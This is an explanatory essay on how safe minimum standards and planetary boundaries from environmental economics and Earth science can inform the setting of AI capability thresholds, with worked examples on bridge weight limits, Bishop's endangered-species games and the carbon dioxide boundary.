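# What safe minimum standards and planetary boundaries teach about AI capability thresholds

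## Limits, danger points and safety margins

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which an artificial intelligence (AI) system's developer must add safeguards, restrict who may use the system, or stop. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the main developers watch three areas: cyber-attacks, biological risks and AI that automates AI research. Nobody knows how capable a model must be to do very great harm in any of these areas, so developers set thresholds in advance and try to place them below that level.

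Environmental economists and Earth scientists have worked on rules like AI capability thresholds since the 1950s. A fish stock may collapse below a size that biologists can only estimate, and a clear lake may turn murky at a level of fertiliser run-off that nobody can determine in advance. Some scholars would keep to a fixed minimum unless the cost was intolerable. Others set the limit at the cautious end of the scientific uncertainty. Their critics distrust fixed limits and would weigh costs against benefits each time. AI developers published their first thresholds only in 2023, so they could draw on decades of environmental argument and practice. It is hard to tell how much of it applies to AI, partly because people use "threshold" to mean several different things.

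### Danger point, limit and duty

A hypothetical example shows the difference between a limit, a danger point and a safety margin. Engineers survey an old road bridge and conclude that it will collapse under a single lorry weighing somewhere between 40 and 60 tonnes. They cannot narrow the range without loading the bridge until it falls. The council sets a limit of 25 tonnes, and any heavier lorry must take a 30-kilometre detour.

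The *danger point* is the load at which the bridge collapses, whatever anyone believes that load to be. The *limit* is the number the council chose to put on the sign. The *duty* is to take the detour. The *safety margin* is the distance between the limit and the estimated danger point, which is 15 tonnes measured from the low end of the engineers' range and 25 tonnes measured from the middle.

Suppose a driver ignores the sign and gets a 30-tonne lorry across. The crossing shows only that the bridge can bear 30 tonnes, which the engineers already thought. It is very little evidence about 45 tonnes, and it gives the driver little reason to think the council was too timid. A lorry over the limit uses up some of the safety margin, usually with no other effect. Even a 24-tonne lorry, which is under the limit, is safe only if the survey was roughly right.

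Two councils with the same bridge survey could set weight limits of 25 and 35 tonnes without either making an engineering mistake, because the choice also depends on how bad they think a collapse would be and how much they mind the detour. Experts made this point about AI at a workshop that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, held with the UK AI Security Institute. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that they saw a threshold as an answer to how safe is safe enough. A threshold therefore contains a value judgement, which a precise-looking probability can hide.

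The same limit can carry different duties. The council could let heavy lorries cross one at a time at walking pace, require a permit, or close the road to them. A sign with no duty attached only provides information. In AI, the danger point would be, for example, the level of ability at which a model actually enables an untrained person to make a dangerous virus. The limit is the level of ability written into a company's policy, and the duty is what the company must do when a model reaches it. ARC Evals' *Responsible scaling practices*, an early proposal for such policies, already listed "limits", the test results that would show further scaling to be unsafe, separately from "protections", the precautions needed to contain the risk.

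In a 2010 talk, Johan Rockström, the Earth scientist who led the work on planetary boundaries, used a waterfall to distinguish the limit from the danger point. He compared humanity to a man at the edge of Victoria Falls and pointed to a fence upstream. The edge is the danger point and the fence is the limit. The geographer Stephanie Wakefield retells this in a hostile essay, *Frontier Panic* (2026). She sees the same fence in AI thresholds and objects that people travel from all over the world to stand at that edge. She argues that new forms and abilities emerge at frontiers, and that a fence shuts people out of them. Her objection does not show that the drop is imaginary, but it does show that a margin has drawbacks, such as the unnecessary detour that every lorry between 25 and 40 tonnes makes if the survey is right.

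A safety margin allows for errors in estimating where the danger point lies and in measuring how close a model is to it. The second kind of error is serious for AI. Evaluators often measure "uplift", the amount by which a model's help raises people's success at a dangerous task, and a small trial gives an imprecise estimate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two ways to compare such a result with a limit: the average uplift must lie below it, or the upper end of the confidence interval must. If the limit is 10 percentage points and a trial finds an average uplift of 7, with an interval from 1 to 13, the model passes the first test but fails the second. The second test has a built-in margin that widens when the trial is poor, which gives the developer a reason to run a better one.

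A limit's *control variable* is the measured quantity used to express it. A bridge's weight limit is expressed in tonnes, though the bridge breaks from stress in its girders, which also depends on axle spacing and speed. Capability thresholds are expressed in terms of what a model can do. The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, reports that they are the most common type in company policies but concedes that capability is an indirect proxy for risk. A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood and severity of harm itself. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give the example of a rule that the chance of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They find risk thresholds more principled,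 but risk is much harder to estimate than capability. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions.

### Hard caps, weighted tradeoffs and escape clauses

A fire engine weighing 28 tonnes reaches the bridge while a house burns on the far side. If the limit is a *hard cap*, which applies whatever the consequences, the engine takes the detour. Under a *weighted tradeoff*, which compares harms and benefits in each case with no fixed limit, someone has to judge how likely the bridge is to collapse and whether the rescue is worth that risk. An *escape clause* lifts or loosens a limit under stated conditions, such as a sign that reads "25 tonnes, emergency vehicles 32".

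Let *x* be the load, *B(x)* the benefit of letting it cross, *p(x)* the chance of collapse and *D* the damage if the bridge falls. A weighted tradeoff picks the load with the highest value of *B(x)* − *p(x)D*. A hard cap *L* picks the load with the highest *B(x)* among those no heavier than *L*. Under the cap, the risk term *p(x)D* matters only when somebody chooses *L*. Pharand-Deschênes's *Earth Is the Training Distribution*, an essay on AI and the Earth system, draws the same contrast in optimisation terms, between a soft constraint, which other terms can outweigh, and a hard constraint, which determines which options are available.

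A weighted tradeoff is hard to calculate when the chance of disaster is poorly known. Suppose a 30-tonne crane arrives at the bridge, a collapse would cost £20 million, and the detour would cost £300. If the crane's chance of bringing down the bridge is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is £200 and it should cross. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is £2,000 and it should take the detour. The engineers cannot tell from the survey which chance is right, because it gives a range of 40 to 60 tonnes and they do not know how often surveys of this kind are badly wrong. The decision therefore depends on the number with the weakest evidence, and the haulier who estimates it would like it to be small. This is a large part of the case for a fixed limit. The case against is that a cap gives the wrong answer whenever reaching the other side is worth more than the risk, as with the burning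 house, and no council can foresee every such case.

Many rules combine the three devices. Koessler and colleagues discuss the British principle that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, treats a yearly risk of death above roughly 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as unacceptable outside exceptional circumstances. Below that limit, the employer must keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. The rule therefore includes a cap, an exception to the cap, and a comparison of costs and benefits that favours safety.

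Regulators can also weigh benefits against harms before they set a limit. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Bengüsu Özcan of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, compared AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. Özcan found that government agencies in those industries commonly decide what level of risk is acceptable by weighing a technology's advantages against its harms. Companies must then show that they meet that level, and they cannot redo the weighing for each product. Seen this way, much of the disagreement over caps and tradeoffs is about whether a regulator does the weighing in advance or a company does it on reaching the limit.

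Weighing costs against benefits is not always the laxer choice. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that where harm spreads through connected systems, each delay multiplies the eventual cost, while extra guardrails only add to it. The comparison can then favour acting early on incomplete evidence. This depends on the harm actually spreading that way, which they leave for later work to establish case by case.

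### The three families of limits

A *safe minimum standard* is a limit, in the sense above, that requires keeping a resource, such as a species or a fishery, above the level where loss becomes irreversible, unless the cost of doing so is intolerable. The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the standard in 1952, and Richard Bishop made the exception for intolerable cost central to it in 1978.

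A *planetary boundary* is a limit for one process of the Earth system, such as climate change or the loss of species, set at the cautious end of the scientific uncertainty. Rockström and many co-authors published the idea in *Nature* in 2009 and attached no legal duty to the limits. The aim is to keep the planet within the fairly stable conditions of the Holocene, the period since the last ice age (Legal Planet, *How useful are "planetary boundaries"?*, 2009). In the 2015 version, each of the nine boundaries is followed by a zone of uncertainty and then a zone of high risk (P2P Foundation, *Planetary Boundaries*).

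A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy that ties capability thresholds to precautions. The evaluation group METR described the early form, the "responsible scaling policy", as specifying what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections and when it would be too dangerous to continue. The AI company Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to AISafety.info's *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)?* Sixteen developers committed to similar policies at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and legislation in California and the European Union increasingly requires them. The limits in these policies are often vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points to phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which identify the right concern but give no enforceable number.

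### The existing comparisons

People who look for a model for AI thresholds mostly turn to nuclear power and aviation, because those industries set precise limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, wants the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The OECD's account of its workshop discusses such figures under the heading "Beware the analogy". Participants, who spoke for themselves and not for the OECD, cautioned that advanced AI is new and keeps changing, so there are few past incidents to count. They added that it is general-purpose, so nobody can list all the ways people will use it. Other participants replied that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to discuss thresholds.

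That reply deals with the first reason better than with the second. Jackson and colleagues explain why. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a catastrophic accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. Engineers could do this even though there had been hardly any catastrophes to count, because they could specify in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail. We have no such list for a general-purpose model in an open-ended setting, and more years of operation will not necessarily supply one. Ecosystems are more like AI than reactors are in this respect, because nobody has a complete list of a rainforest's parts and there is only one Earth from which to collect accident statistics.

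Very little work compares AI thresholds with ecological limits. Twelve searches in December 2026, five on the preprint server arXiv and seven on the wider web, found no study that tests developers' capability thresholds against the ecological record. Two of the searches named safe minimum standards, and neither found anyone applying them to AI. The searches may have missed individual papers, but they are unlikely to have missed a developed literature.

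Existing work mostly sets limits on something other than AI capability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the "Doughnut", a chart of social minimums and planetary boundaries, to judge AI's effects on society and nature. In its hypothetical scenario, AI improves health and education but worsens inequality, and data centres use more water and emit more carbon. Pharand-Deschênes wants hard limits on the resources that computing consumes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a model for cooperation between states, but not for setting a threshold. Kolt and colleagues borrow the precautionary principle from environmental law but discuss neither planetary boundaries nor safe minimum standards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (October 2026) comes closer in form to a limit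 on capability. It describes a proposal to operate AI below the level of capability at which people lose effective control, and argues that a capability threshold needs a "safe operating limit" beside it.

The nearest direct comparison is Silicon Boundaries, a project of the University of Oxford and the research group Theia Finance Labs. Its report, *Silicon Boundaries* (Thomä and Caldecott, 2026), applies the idea of planetary boundaries to the effects of computing on society, from loneliness to financial stability. The effects it lists include AI-enabled cyber-attacks and the misuse of biology and chemistry, which company frameworks also cover. The project has not yet put numbers on its boundaries. A diagram in the report shows 1.5°C as the boundary for carbon and question marks for silicon. The project defines a boundary as the point where the technology's harm to social stability outweighs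 its benefits, so setting one requires weighing the two.

The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries* acknowledges that the climate analogy is imperfect. It contrasts social thresholds, which move as societies adapt, with "relatively clear physical thresholds" in the climate, and lists 1.5 and 2 degrees among the latter. But those two figures are limits that governments negotiated and wrote into the 2015 Paris Agreement. The danger points, such as the warming at which an ice sheet becomes unstable, remain uncertain. The contrast is still partly right, because better institutions can make a society more resilient to AI but cannot change the melting point of ice. A lesson about how to choose a limit under uncertainty might therefore apply to AI even if a lesson that assumes a fixed danger point does not, so each lesson has to be assessed separately.

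## Keeping a safe minimum unless the cost is intolerable

The safe minimum standard grew out of work on soil. Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup first learned about conservation during summers on his grandfather's farm, as Vaughn (1997) recounts in *Siegfried Von Ciriacy-Wantrup and His Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation*. He joined the University of California in 1938 and set out the standard for economists in *Resource Conservation* (1952). His *Dollars and Sense in Conservation* (1951), a 40-page abridgement for farmers published while the book was in press, gives the core of the argument in plain words.

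### The critical zone

Soil, groundwater, forests and animals renew themselves, so people can use them indefinitely if they don't deplete these resources too far. Many of them have what Ciriacy-Wantrup called a *critical zone*, a range in which further depletion becomes impossible to reverse, or too expensive to be worth reversing. Once people had destroyed the passenger pigeon's breeding stock, no amount of money could restore it. Farmers who pump too much from a groundwater basin can compact it or draw in salt water. Keeping a safe minimum standard means keeping the resource above this zone.

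Seidl and Tisdell (2000), in *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard*, draw the zone as a safety margin between two levels. The lower is the danger point, where recovery stops being worth its cost, and the upper is the limit. They stress that Ciriacy-Wantrup had mainly economic irreversibility in mind, which depends on technology, institutions and what people want. He noted that higher crop prices had brought farmers back to soils they had once abandoned as too costly to restore. His danger points therefore moved as society changed. A safe minimum standard can accommodate moving thresholds because it included them from the start, though the Silicon Boundaries project sees them as a difference between social harms and the climate.

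Ciriacy-Wantrup began his case for paying to stay out of the zone with how farmers treat risk. He observed that, contrary to what economists usually assumed, farmers reject the plan with the highest expected profit over time if a wrong guess about prices would bankrupt them, and choose a more flexible plan that earns less. He thought a country should treat its soil and water the same way, because depleting them beyond recovery leaves it fewer ways to respond to later events. He admitted that nobody could say exactly where the zone began, or that losing any particular acreage would hurt the nation, so some of the effort of staying clear would be wasted. He counted that waste as the cost of the standard, and judged it moderate compared with the possible losses and with what countries already spend on defence and on preventing epidemics.

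This argument holds only if the cost is small and fairly well known, while the loss is large and unknown. In *The Economics of Endangered Species*, Bishop (1977) gives a good reason to expect a small cost for species. A species can survive as a remnant population with enough habitat, so protecting it is usually cheap if people are causing the decline and act before the situation is desperate. Seidl and Tisdell doubt that the cost is still small in general, since most conservation problems of the 1950s were local and today's often are not. AI developers cannot assume a small cost either. A company that holds back its best model might lose much of its revenue, and the public might lose whatever good the model would have done.

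Ciriacy-Wantrup also thought it was generally impractical to express the standard as a single quantity. He preferred rules about practices, such as terracing a slope or leaving a certain number of seed trees per acre. An inspector can check whether the seed trees were left without knowing where the critical zone starts. The AI counterpart would be a rule that every developer must protect its models from theft, whatever those models can do.

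He wanted the minimum kept "under all conditions" and asked economists to find the cheapest way to keep it. That rule is close to a hard cap. The exception for intolerable cost came later, along with an attempt to formalize the idea mathematically.

### Bishop's game and its reversal

Richard Bishop, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, used the California condor as his test case. About 50 of these vultures remained in the 1970s, and their last major nesting area was also a promising place to look for oil. Nobody could say what a species would be worth to later generations. Researchers had screened only about 2 per cent of flowering plants for alkaloids, the group of compounds that includes morphine and quinine. Some American states had paid bounties on horseshoe crabs, which medical researchers later found useful for detecting bacterial toxins. The condor might never be useful, but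 a government that let it die out would be relying on that without knowing how likely it was.

Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, based the safe minimum standard on game theory. Ciriacy-Wantrup had already compared conservation to a game between people and nature, in which people must move without knowing how likely each of nature's moves is. One way to play such a game is the *minimax-loss* rule, under which people choose the option whose largest possible loss is smallest.

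Suppose a wild plant contains the only cure for a disease, and nobody knows whether the disease will ever strike. Protecting the plant costs the government 10 whether or not it does. Letting the plant die out costs nothing if the disease never strikes and 100 if it does. Under the minimax-loss rule, the government chooses the option with the smaller maximum loss, so it protects the plant. It doesn't need to estimate how likely the disease is. Economists call this the insurance game because the 10 works like a premium.

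Thirteen years later, Bishop helped to undo this argument. In *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard*, Ready and Bishop (1991) described a second game that they found as plausible as the first. This time the disease is certain to strike, but nobody knows whether the plant contains a cure. A government that lets the plant go loses 100 either way. If it protects the plant, it loses 10 if the cure is there, but 110 if it is not, because it has paid for protection and suffers the epidemic as well. The largest possible loss is now 110 with protection and 100 without it, so under the same rule, which minimizes the largest possible loss, the government lets the plant die out. Protection is now like a lottery ticket, because it may bring a large gain but makes the worst case worse. Ready and Bishop concluded that the standard has intuitive appeal but that game theory cannot justify it.

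The result is awkward because most real species fit both stories. Nobody knows which diseases will strike or which plants hold cures, so a government could get whichever answer it wanted by choosing which of the two to treat as settled.

In *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations of the safe minimum standard*, Palmini (1999) replied that game theory can justify the standard. Seidl and Tisdell report that he faulted the minimax-loss rule for ignoring the extra loss from a wrong choice and proposed minimizing the largest *regret* instead. Regret is the difference between the loss a government suffers and the smallest loss it could have had in the same circumstances. If the epidemic comes and the plant turns out to be useless, a government that protected the plant loses 110. Without protecting it, the government would have lost 100, so its regret is 10.

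| What is uncertain | Choice | Loss if the plant is needed and works | Loss if it is not needed or does not work | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the disease strikes | Protect | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Whether the disease strikes | Let go | 100 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Whether the plant holds a cure | Protect | 10 | 110 | 110 | 10 |
| Whether the plant holds a cure | Let go | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

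The largest regrets are the same in both games, 10 for protecting the plant and 90 for letting it go, so a government that minimizes its largest regret protects the plant in both. The reversal under the minimax-loss rule came from counting a loss of 100 that the government could not have avoided. That loss cancels out when the government compares regrets or expected losses, so anyone who puts the chance that the plant will matter above one in ten would protect it in either game.

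Minimizing regret also limits how much the government will pay for protection. Let protection cost *c* and the lost benefit be *b*. The largest regret is *c* if the government protects the plant and *b* − *c* if it doesn't, so it protects the plant only if *c* is less than half of *b*. With a benefit of 100 and a cost of 60, the regrets would be 60 and 40, and the government would not protect the plant. Under the minimax-loss rule in the insurance game, it would pay anything up to 100.

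This is a real repair, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that it still requires *b*, the largest benefit the species might bring, which nobody knows. Seidl and Tisdell make this objection and add that people can still argue over which game and which rule to use. The second is that an option nobody would take can change the answer. Suppose a speculator offers to use the plant's land for a venture that gains 200 if the disease stays away and loses 1,000 if it strikes. The venture's largest regret is 990, so the government rejects it. But the best possible result without the disease is now a gain of 200, which raises the largest regret to 210 for protecting the plant and 200 for letting it go. Under the rule, the government should now let the plant go, even though it rejected the offer that changed the answer.

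An AI developer can run into the same reversal. Suppose holding a model back costs 10, and releasing it may or may not lead to a disaster that costs 100. Under the minimax-loss rule, the developer holds it back. If the developer instead believes the disaster will come anyway unless its own restraint happens to prevent it, holding back can lose 110 and release can lose only 100, so under the same rule the developer releases the model. A developer who argues that restraint is pointless because the danger will arrive regardless is in effect claiming to be in the second case. Under the regret rule, that claim would justify release only if holding back also cost more than half as much as the disaster.

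### The case without the game

Ciriacy-Wantrup's original reasoning never depended on a payoff table, and later defenders of the safe minimum standard have mostly returned to that reasoning. They have had to answer economists who saw no need for a separate standard. John Krutilla and Anthony Fisher, of the research institute Resources for the Future, had a rival method, which Bishop's 1977 paper describes at length. An analyst first checks whether development makes sense before counting the damage to nature, and often finds that it does not. If it does, the analyst compares its benefits with the measurable benefits of preservation. If development still comes out ahead, the analyst gives preservation the benefit of the doubt, because several of its benefits can't be measured. One is *quasi-option value*, the gain from putting off an irreversible step until better information arrives. Another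 is *existence value*, what people would pay just to know that the blue whale survives.

Smith and Krutilla (1979) answered Bishop's article in a comment, *Endangered Species, Irreversibilities, and Uncertainty*. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, describe the general objection from this side of the profession, which is that a safe minimum standard is unnecessary. On this view, an analyst can count possible large losses from extinction as costs and use option values to allow for uncertainty, while fairness between generations is a matter for non-economists.

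Bishop and Scott reply that the analyst cannot justify any choice of probabilities. They imagine a dam that will cool a river. The cooling might stop a species of fish from spawning, but the dam might also create new spawning grounds in warmer water downstream. A traditional way to deal with ignorance is to give every outcome the same probability. Extinction then gets one half if the outcomes are extinction and survival, but one third if the analyst counts survival in the old grounds and survival in the new ones separately, even though the river is the same. Bishop and Scott call this situation "nescience", in which people cannot even list everything that might happen, let alone assign probabilities.

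They draw some support from Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1972 worked out how a rational person could choose with no information about probabilities. Such a person may look only at the best and worst outcomes, so it can be rational to prepare for the worst. The support is limited because betting everything on the best outcome passes the same test, and anyone who prepares for the worst still faces Ready and Bishop's reversal. Bishop and Scott themselves say that the most terrible thing anyone can imagine is probably not a sound basis for choosing. Their rule of thumb is to use ordinary economic tools for ordinary business and apply the safe minimum standard when a species' survival is at stake.

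A more damaging challenge is that the losses may not be large. David Simpson and Amy Craft estimated that losing a quarter of the world's species would cost pharmaceutical research $111 billion, or about 0.01 per cent of projected world output. There are so many species that losing one hardly affects the search for drugs. Bishop and Scott answer that the estimate leaves out farming, energy and the natural systems that support life. They also object to its discount rate of 3 per cent a year, at which a dollar of harm a century from now counts for about five cents today. Their reply shows that large losses remain possible, but not that losing any single species is likely to cause one. Governments need some reason to think it is, because they apply the rule species by species. People who apply the idea to AI likewise need a reason to think that each capability they want to limit is likely to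 cause a large loss.

Alan Randall and Michael Farmer moved the argument from economics to ethics. They wanted to keep biodiversity out of everyday trades, in which giving up 90 cents' worth of it for a dollar's worth of ground beef counts as a gain. Bishop and Scott report that Randall and Farmer examined three major schools of ethics and found that all three support considering a safe minimum to protect future generations. The theories could agree for different reasons. Someone who judges actions by their results will want to avoid a collapse that ruins many lives. Someone who thinks rules are fair if people would accept them without knowing which generation they belong to will not want to risk being born after the collapse. Someone who believes in strict duties to others will say that nobody may destroy what later people need for a decent life, however profitable the destruction is.

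This agreement is a firmer foundation than the game because it does not depend on how someone draws up a table. But the theories agree only where something vital is at stake, and the condor is hardly vital to a decent human life. An engineered pandemic threatens things that are much more clearly vital, so on this point the argument may suit AI better than it suits many endangered species. The theories also disagree about when to give up the minimum. Someone who judges actions by their results will give it up once keeping it does more harm than good, while someone who believes in strict duties will hold out longer. Their agreement supports having a limit and making it hard to lift, but it does not settle where to put the limit or how much sacrifice is too much to keep it.

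Bishop and Scott add an argument from American trust law. A trustee must take fewer risks with someone else's property than a business owner may take with his own, and must put preserving the property ahead of making it grow. If people alive today hold the Earth in trust for later generations, they should be more careful with it than if only their own interests were involved.

### What counts as intolerable, and who decides

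Bishop proposed keeping the safe minimum unless the social cost of doing so is unacceptably large, because strictly following the minimax-loss rule can require spending too much. If the worst possible loss from extinction were $300 million, a government that followed the rule strictly would pay $299,999,999 to avoid it. By comparison, people insure their houses against fire only when the premium is small enough, and otherwise live with the risk. Seidl and Tisdell regard the exception for cost as a departure from Ciriacy-Wantrup's book, although Bishop traced the comparison with insurance to articles Ciriacy-Wantrup wrote in 1967 and 1970.

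The exception makes the rule more sensible, but it removes the main attraction of the game, which was that it gave a decision without anyone judging how much avoiding the risk is worth. A government that can reject the safe minimum because it costs too much has to make that judgment, at least roughly.

Bishop estimated that protecting the condor would cost less than $3 million a year, mostly from leaving the oil in the ground. He noted that this was perhaps 1 per cent of what Americans spent on chewing gum, but almost any single project looks small beside a whole nation's spending. At the time, the United States listed 188 mammals, birds and reptiles as threatened, and protecting them at $3 million each would have cost $564 million a year. Bishop acknowledged the worry about cumulative cost but replied that most species would be far cheaper to protect, since few others lived where there might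 be oil.

In practice, Bishop's test and Krutilla and Fisher's look almost the same, because both allow development only if the measurable cost of preservation is unacceptably large. They differ over what makes a cost unacceptable. Suppose saving the condor costs $1 million a year more than its measurable benefits. Under Krutilla and Fisher's method, an analyst judges whether the unmeasured benefits probably come to $1 million. Bishop would have the economist report the $1 million and put it in perspective, then let the public decide through its political institutions whether to pay that much for the sake of later generations. He considered this a question of how to share costs between generations, which economists have no special authority to answer.

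Other economists have tried to bring the question back within economics. According to Seidl and Tisdell, Tom Crowards treated the standard in 1998 as a supplement to cost-benefit analysis that either draws attention to issues analysts might overlook or makes them measure the costs and benefits more fully. John Rolfe had earlier called it a way to flag decisions that deserve a closer look. Seidl and Tisdell object that this removes what was distinctive about the idea. They have a point, since a flag that only starts another cost-benefit study leaves the analyst with the same missing numbers.

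A legal procedure can decide whether a cost is intolerable without a formula. *Implementing the Safe Minimum Standard Approach* (Berrens, Brookshire and colleagues, 1998) studied endangered fish in the Colorado and Virgin rivers and found the legal framework of the US Endangered Species Act consistent with a safe minimum standard. The Act protects species by default, and a committee of senior officials can exempt a project. Randall and Farmer similarly called for an "extraordinary decision process" before anyone relaxes the minimum. Under such an arrangement, people who want to cross the limit must justify doing so to someone else. That shift in the burden of proof doesn't require a payoff table or an agreed figure for intolerable cost, and it is probably the part of the standard that AI developers could adopt most directly.

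A total cost also doesn't show who pays. Ulrich Hampicke, whom Seidl and Tisdell discuss, asked for whom the cost is unacceptable. A forest reserve may cost a country very little and still ruin the farmers who lived off the land inside it. Hampicke argued that in many such cases a fairer distribution of wealth would remove the question of unacceptable cost. In 1951, Ciriacy-Wantrup had suggested to Californian farmers that where a conservation rule burdened a farmer too heavily, the public could pay part of the cost, as it already did when it required farmers to help eradicate tuberculosis in cattle.

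## Drawing the limit at the cautious end of the uncertainty

Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop wrote about one hillside, groundwater basin or species at a time. *Planetary Boundaries* (Rockström, Steffen and colleagues, 2009), the long version of a *Nature* article, cites both men among those whose work it extends and applies the idea to the whole Earth. But it drops the exception for intolerable cost. It argues that danger points in the Earth system exist regardless of what people prefer or think politically feasible, so it sets limits without considering the cost of respecting them.

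### How to set a planetary boundary

The first step is to choose a process. Rockström and colleagues looked for processes that keep the planet in its Holocene state and that people could push into abrupt or irreversible change. The change also had to fall within an "ethical time horizon", short enough for today's decisions to affect the change and long enough to cover many generations. They found nine.

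The next step is to choose a control variable for each process. Ideally, it applies everywhere, tracks the process reliably and has decent data behind it. Few quantities meet all three criteria, so the choices are compromises. For biodiversity, the variable is the final damage, measured in extinctions per year. For ocean acidification, it is a chemical proxy, the saturation of surface seawater with aragonite, a mineral from which corals build their skeletons. For phosphorus, it is the human pressure itself, measured as the amount that washes into the sea.

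The third step is to estimate the range in which the danger point may lie, and the fourth is to set the limit at the low end of that range. For the road bridge that engineers expect to fail somewhere between 40 and 60 tonnes, this method would set the limit at 40, whereas the council in that example chose 25. A planetary boundary has a margin below the middle of the range but none below the bottom, so how cautious it is depends on how wide the range is. Overconfident scientists will estimate too narrow a range and set the limit too high.

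The 2015 revision of the planetary boundaries framework gave the gap between the limit and the danger point a second purpose, which is to give people time to act. A world economy that reaches its carbon limit will go on emitting for decades while people replace power stations and vehicles, and the climate responds slowly. Setting the limit at the cautious end leaves some room for that delay, though nobody has calculated how much room each process needs.

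### The carbon dioxide boundary

For climate change, Rockström and colleagues used two control variables. One is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, in parts per million (ppm). The other is radiative forcing, the extra energy that human activities trap, in watts per square metre. They worried mainly about losing the polar ice sheets.

The range comes from the last 65 million years, during which carbon dioxide fell and the planet cooled. James Hansen and his co-authors had estimated that the Earth stayed largely free of ice until the concentration dropped to about 450 ppm, give or take 100. If ice sheets formed somewhere between 550 and 350 ppm on the way down, they might disappear somewhere in the same range on the way back up. The low end, 350 ppm, became the boundary. One acknowledged weakness in this reasoning is that an ice sheet may not melt at the concentration at which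 it formed. A large ice sheet reflects sunlight and its surface sits high in cold air, so it can survive some warmth that would have stopped it from forming. That would put the danger point higher than the range suggests.

A standard approximation converts the limit into degrees of warming. A carbon dioxide concentration of *C* ppm eventually leads to a warming of *S* × log₂(*C*/280), where *S* is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide and 280 ppm is the pre-industrial concentration. *S* is about 3°C in climate models that count only fast feedbacks, such as water vapour and sea ice. Hansen's group added slow feedbacks, such as shrinking ice sheets and shifting vegetation, and got about 6°C.

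| Carbon dioxide | Eventual warming if *S* = 3°C | Eventual warming if *S* = 6°C |
|---|---|---|
| 350 ppm | 1.0°C | 1.9°C |
| 450 ppm | 2.1°C | 4.1°C |
| 550 ppm | 2.9°C | 5.8°C |

At 350 ppm, warming stays just under 2°C even with the pessimistic value. This fits the remark in the planetary boundaries paper that its boundary would very probably also keep warming within the 2°C limit that governments were discussing in 2009.

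How cautious the 350 ppm limit is depends on what "give or take 100" means. If the error follows a bell curve and 100 ppm is one standard deviation, the danger point has a one-in-six chance of lying below the limit. If 100 ppm is two standard deviations, the chance is about one in forty. People could reasonably accept the smaller risk and refuse the larger one, but the phrase "low end of the uncertainty" describes both.

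The air already held about 387 ppm of carbon dioxide when the planetary boundaries were first published. The concentration had passed 350 ppm in 1987, as Thompson (2026) notes in *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them*, so from the start the climate boundary was a level to return to. AI developers mostly set their thresholds above what their models can do at the time, which gives them a chance to prepare that governments never had with the 350 ppm boundary.

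The 2015 revision kept the limit but lowered the top of the range. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Earth has crossed several planetary boundaries* gives the new range as 350 to 450 ppm, down from 350 to 550. By then, scientists had seen more heatwaves, heavier rain and faster ice loss at concentrations below 400, which made it hard to believe that serious danger might start only at 550. The concentration at the time, 396.5 ppm, was about a quarter of the way through the old range but almost halfway through the new one. A government that checked only whether it was over the limit would have had no reason to change course, while one that also tied its effort to its position in the range would have had to speed up.

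In 2026 the carbon dioxide concentration reached 426 ppm, three-quarters of the way through the range. Yet Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, reports that Earth scientists at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research place climate change in the high-risk zone, beyond the range. The second control variable, radiative forcing, probably explains this. Its range runs from 1.0 to 1.5 watts per square metre, and the best estimate for 2011 was already 2.3. Forcing includes methane and other gases that the carbon dioxide figure leaves out, so it is usually the stricter test. Judged by carbon dioxide alone, climate change would look one category safer.

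### Limits for processes with no known danger point

The climate boundary is based on evidence about ice sheets. For several other processes, Rockström and colleagues knew of no danger point for the planet as a whole, and some ecologists doubt that most ecosystems have sharp danger points even locally. The researchers still included these processes because losing forests or polluting rivers can weaken the planet's ability to absorb other shocks, and many local collapses can add up to a global problem.

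Nitrogen shows how such a limit comes about. Farmers and factories turn nitrogen gas from the air into fertiliser, and much of it ends up in rivers and coastal seas, where it feeds algae that use up the oxygen. Lakes and bays can flip suddenly from clear to murky, but nobody has found a level at which the whole Earth does. "Planetary Boundaries: Exploring the Safe Operating Space for Humanity" proposed limiting the nitrogen people convert to 35 million tonnes a year. Its text describes that figure as about a quarter of what people were converting at the time, but its table describes it as about a quarter of what land ecosystems convert naturally. The paper gives no reason for choosing a quarter in either place, and it calls the number "a first guess only".

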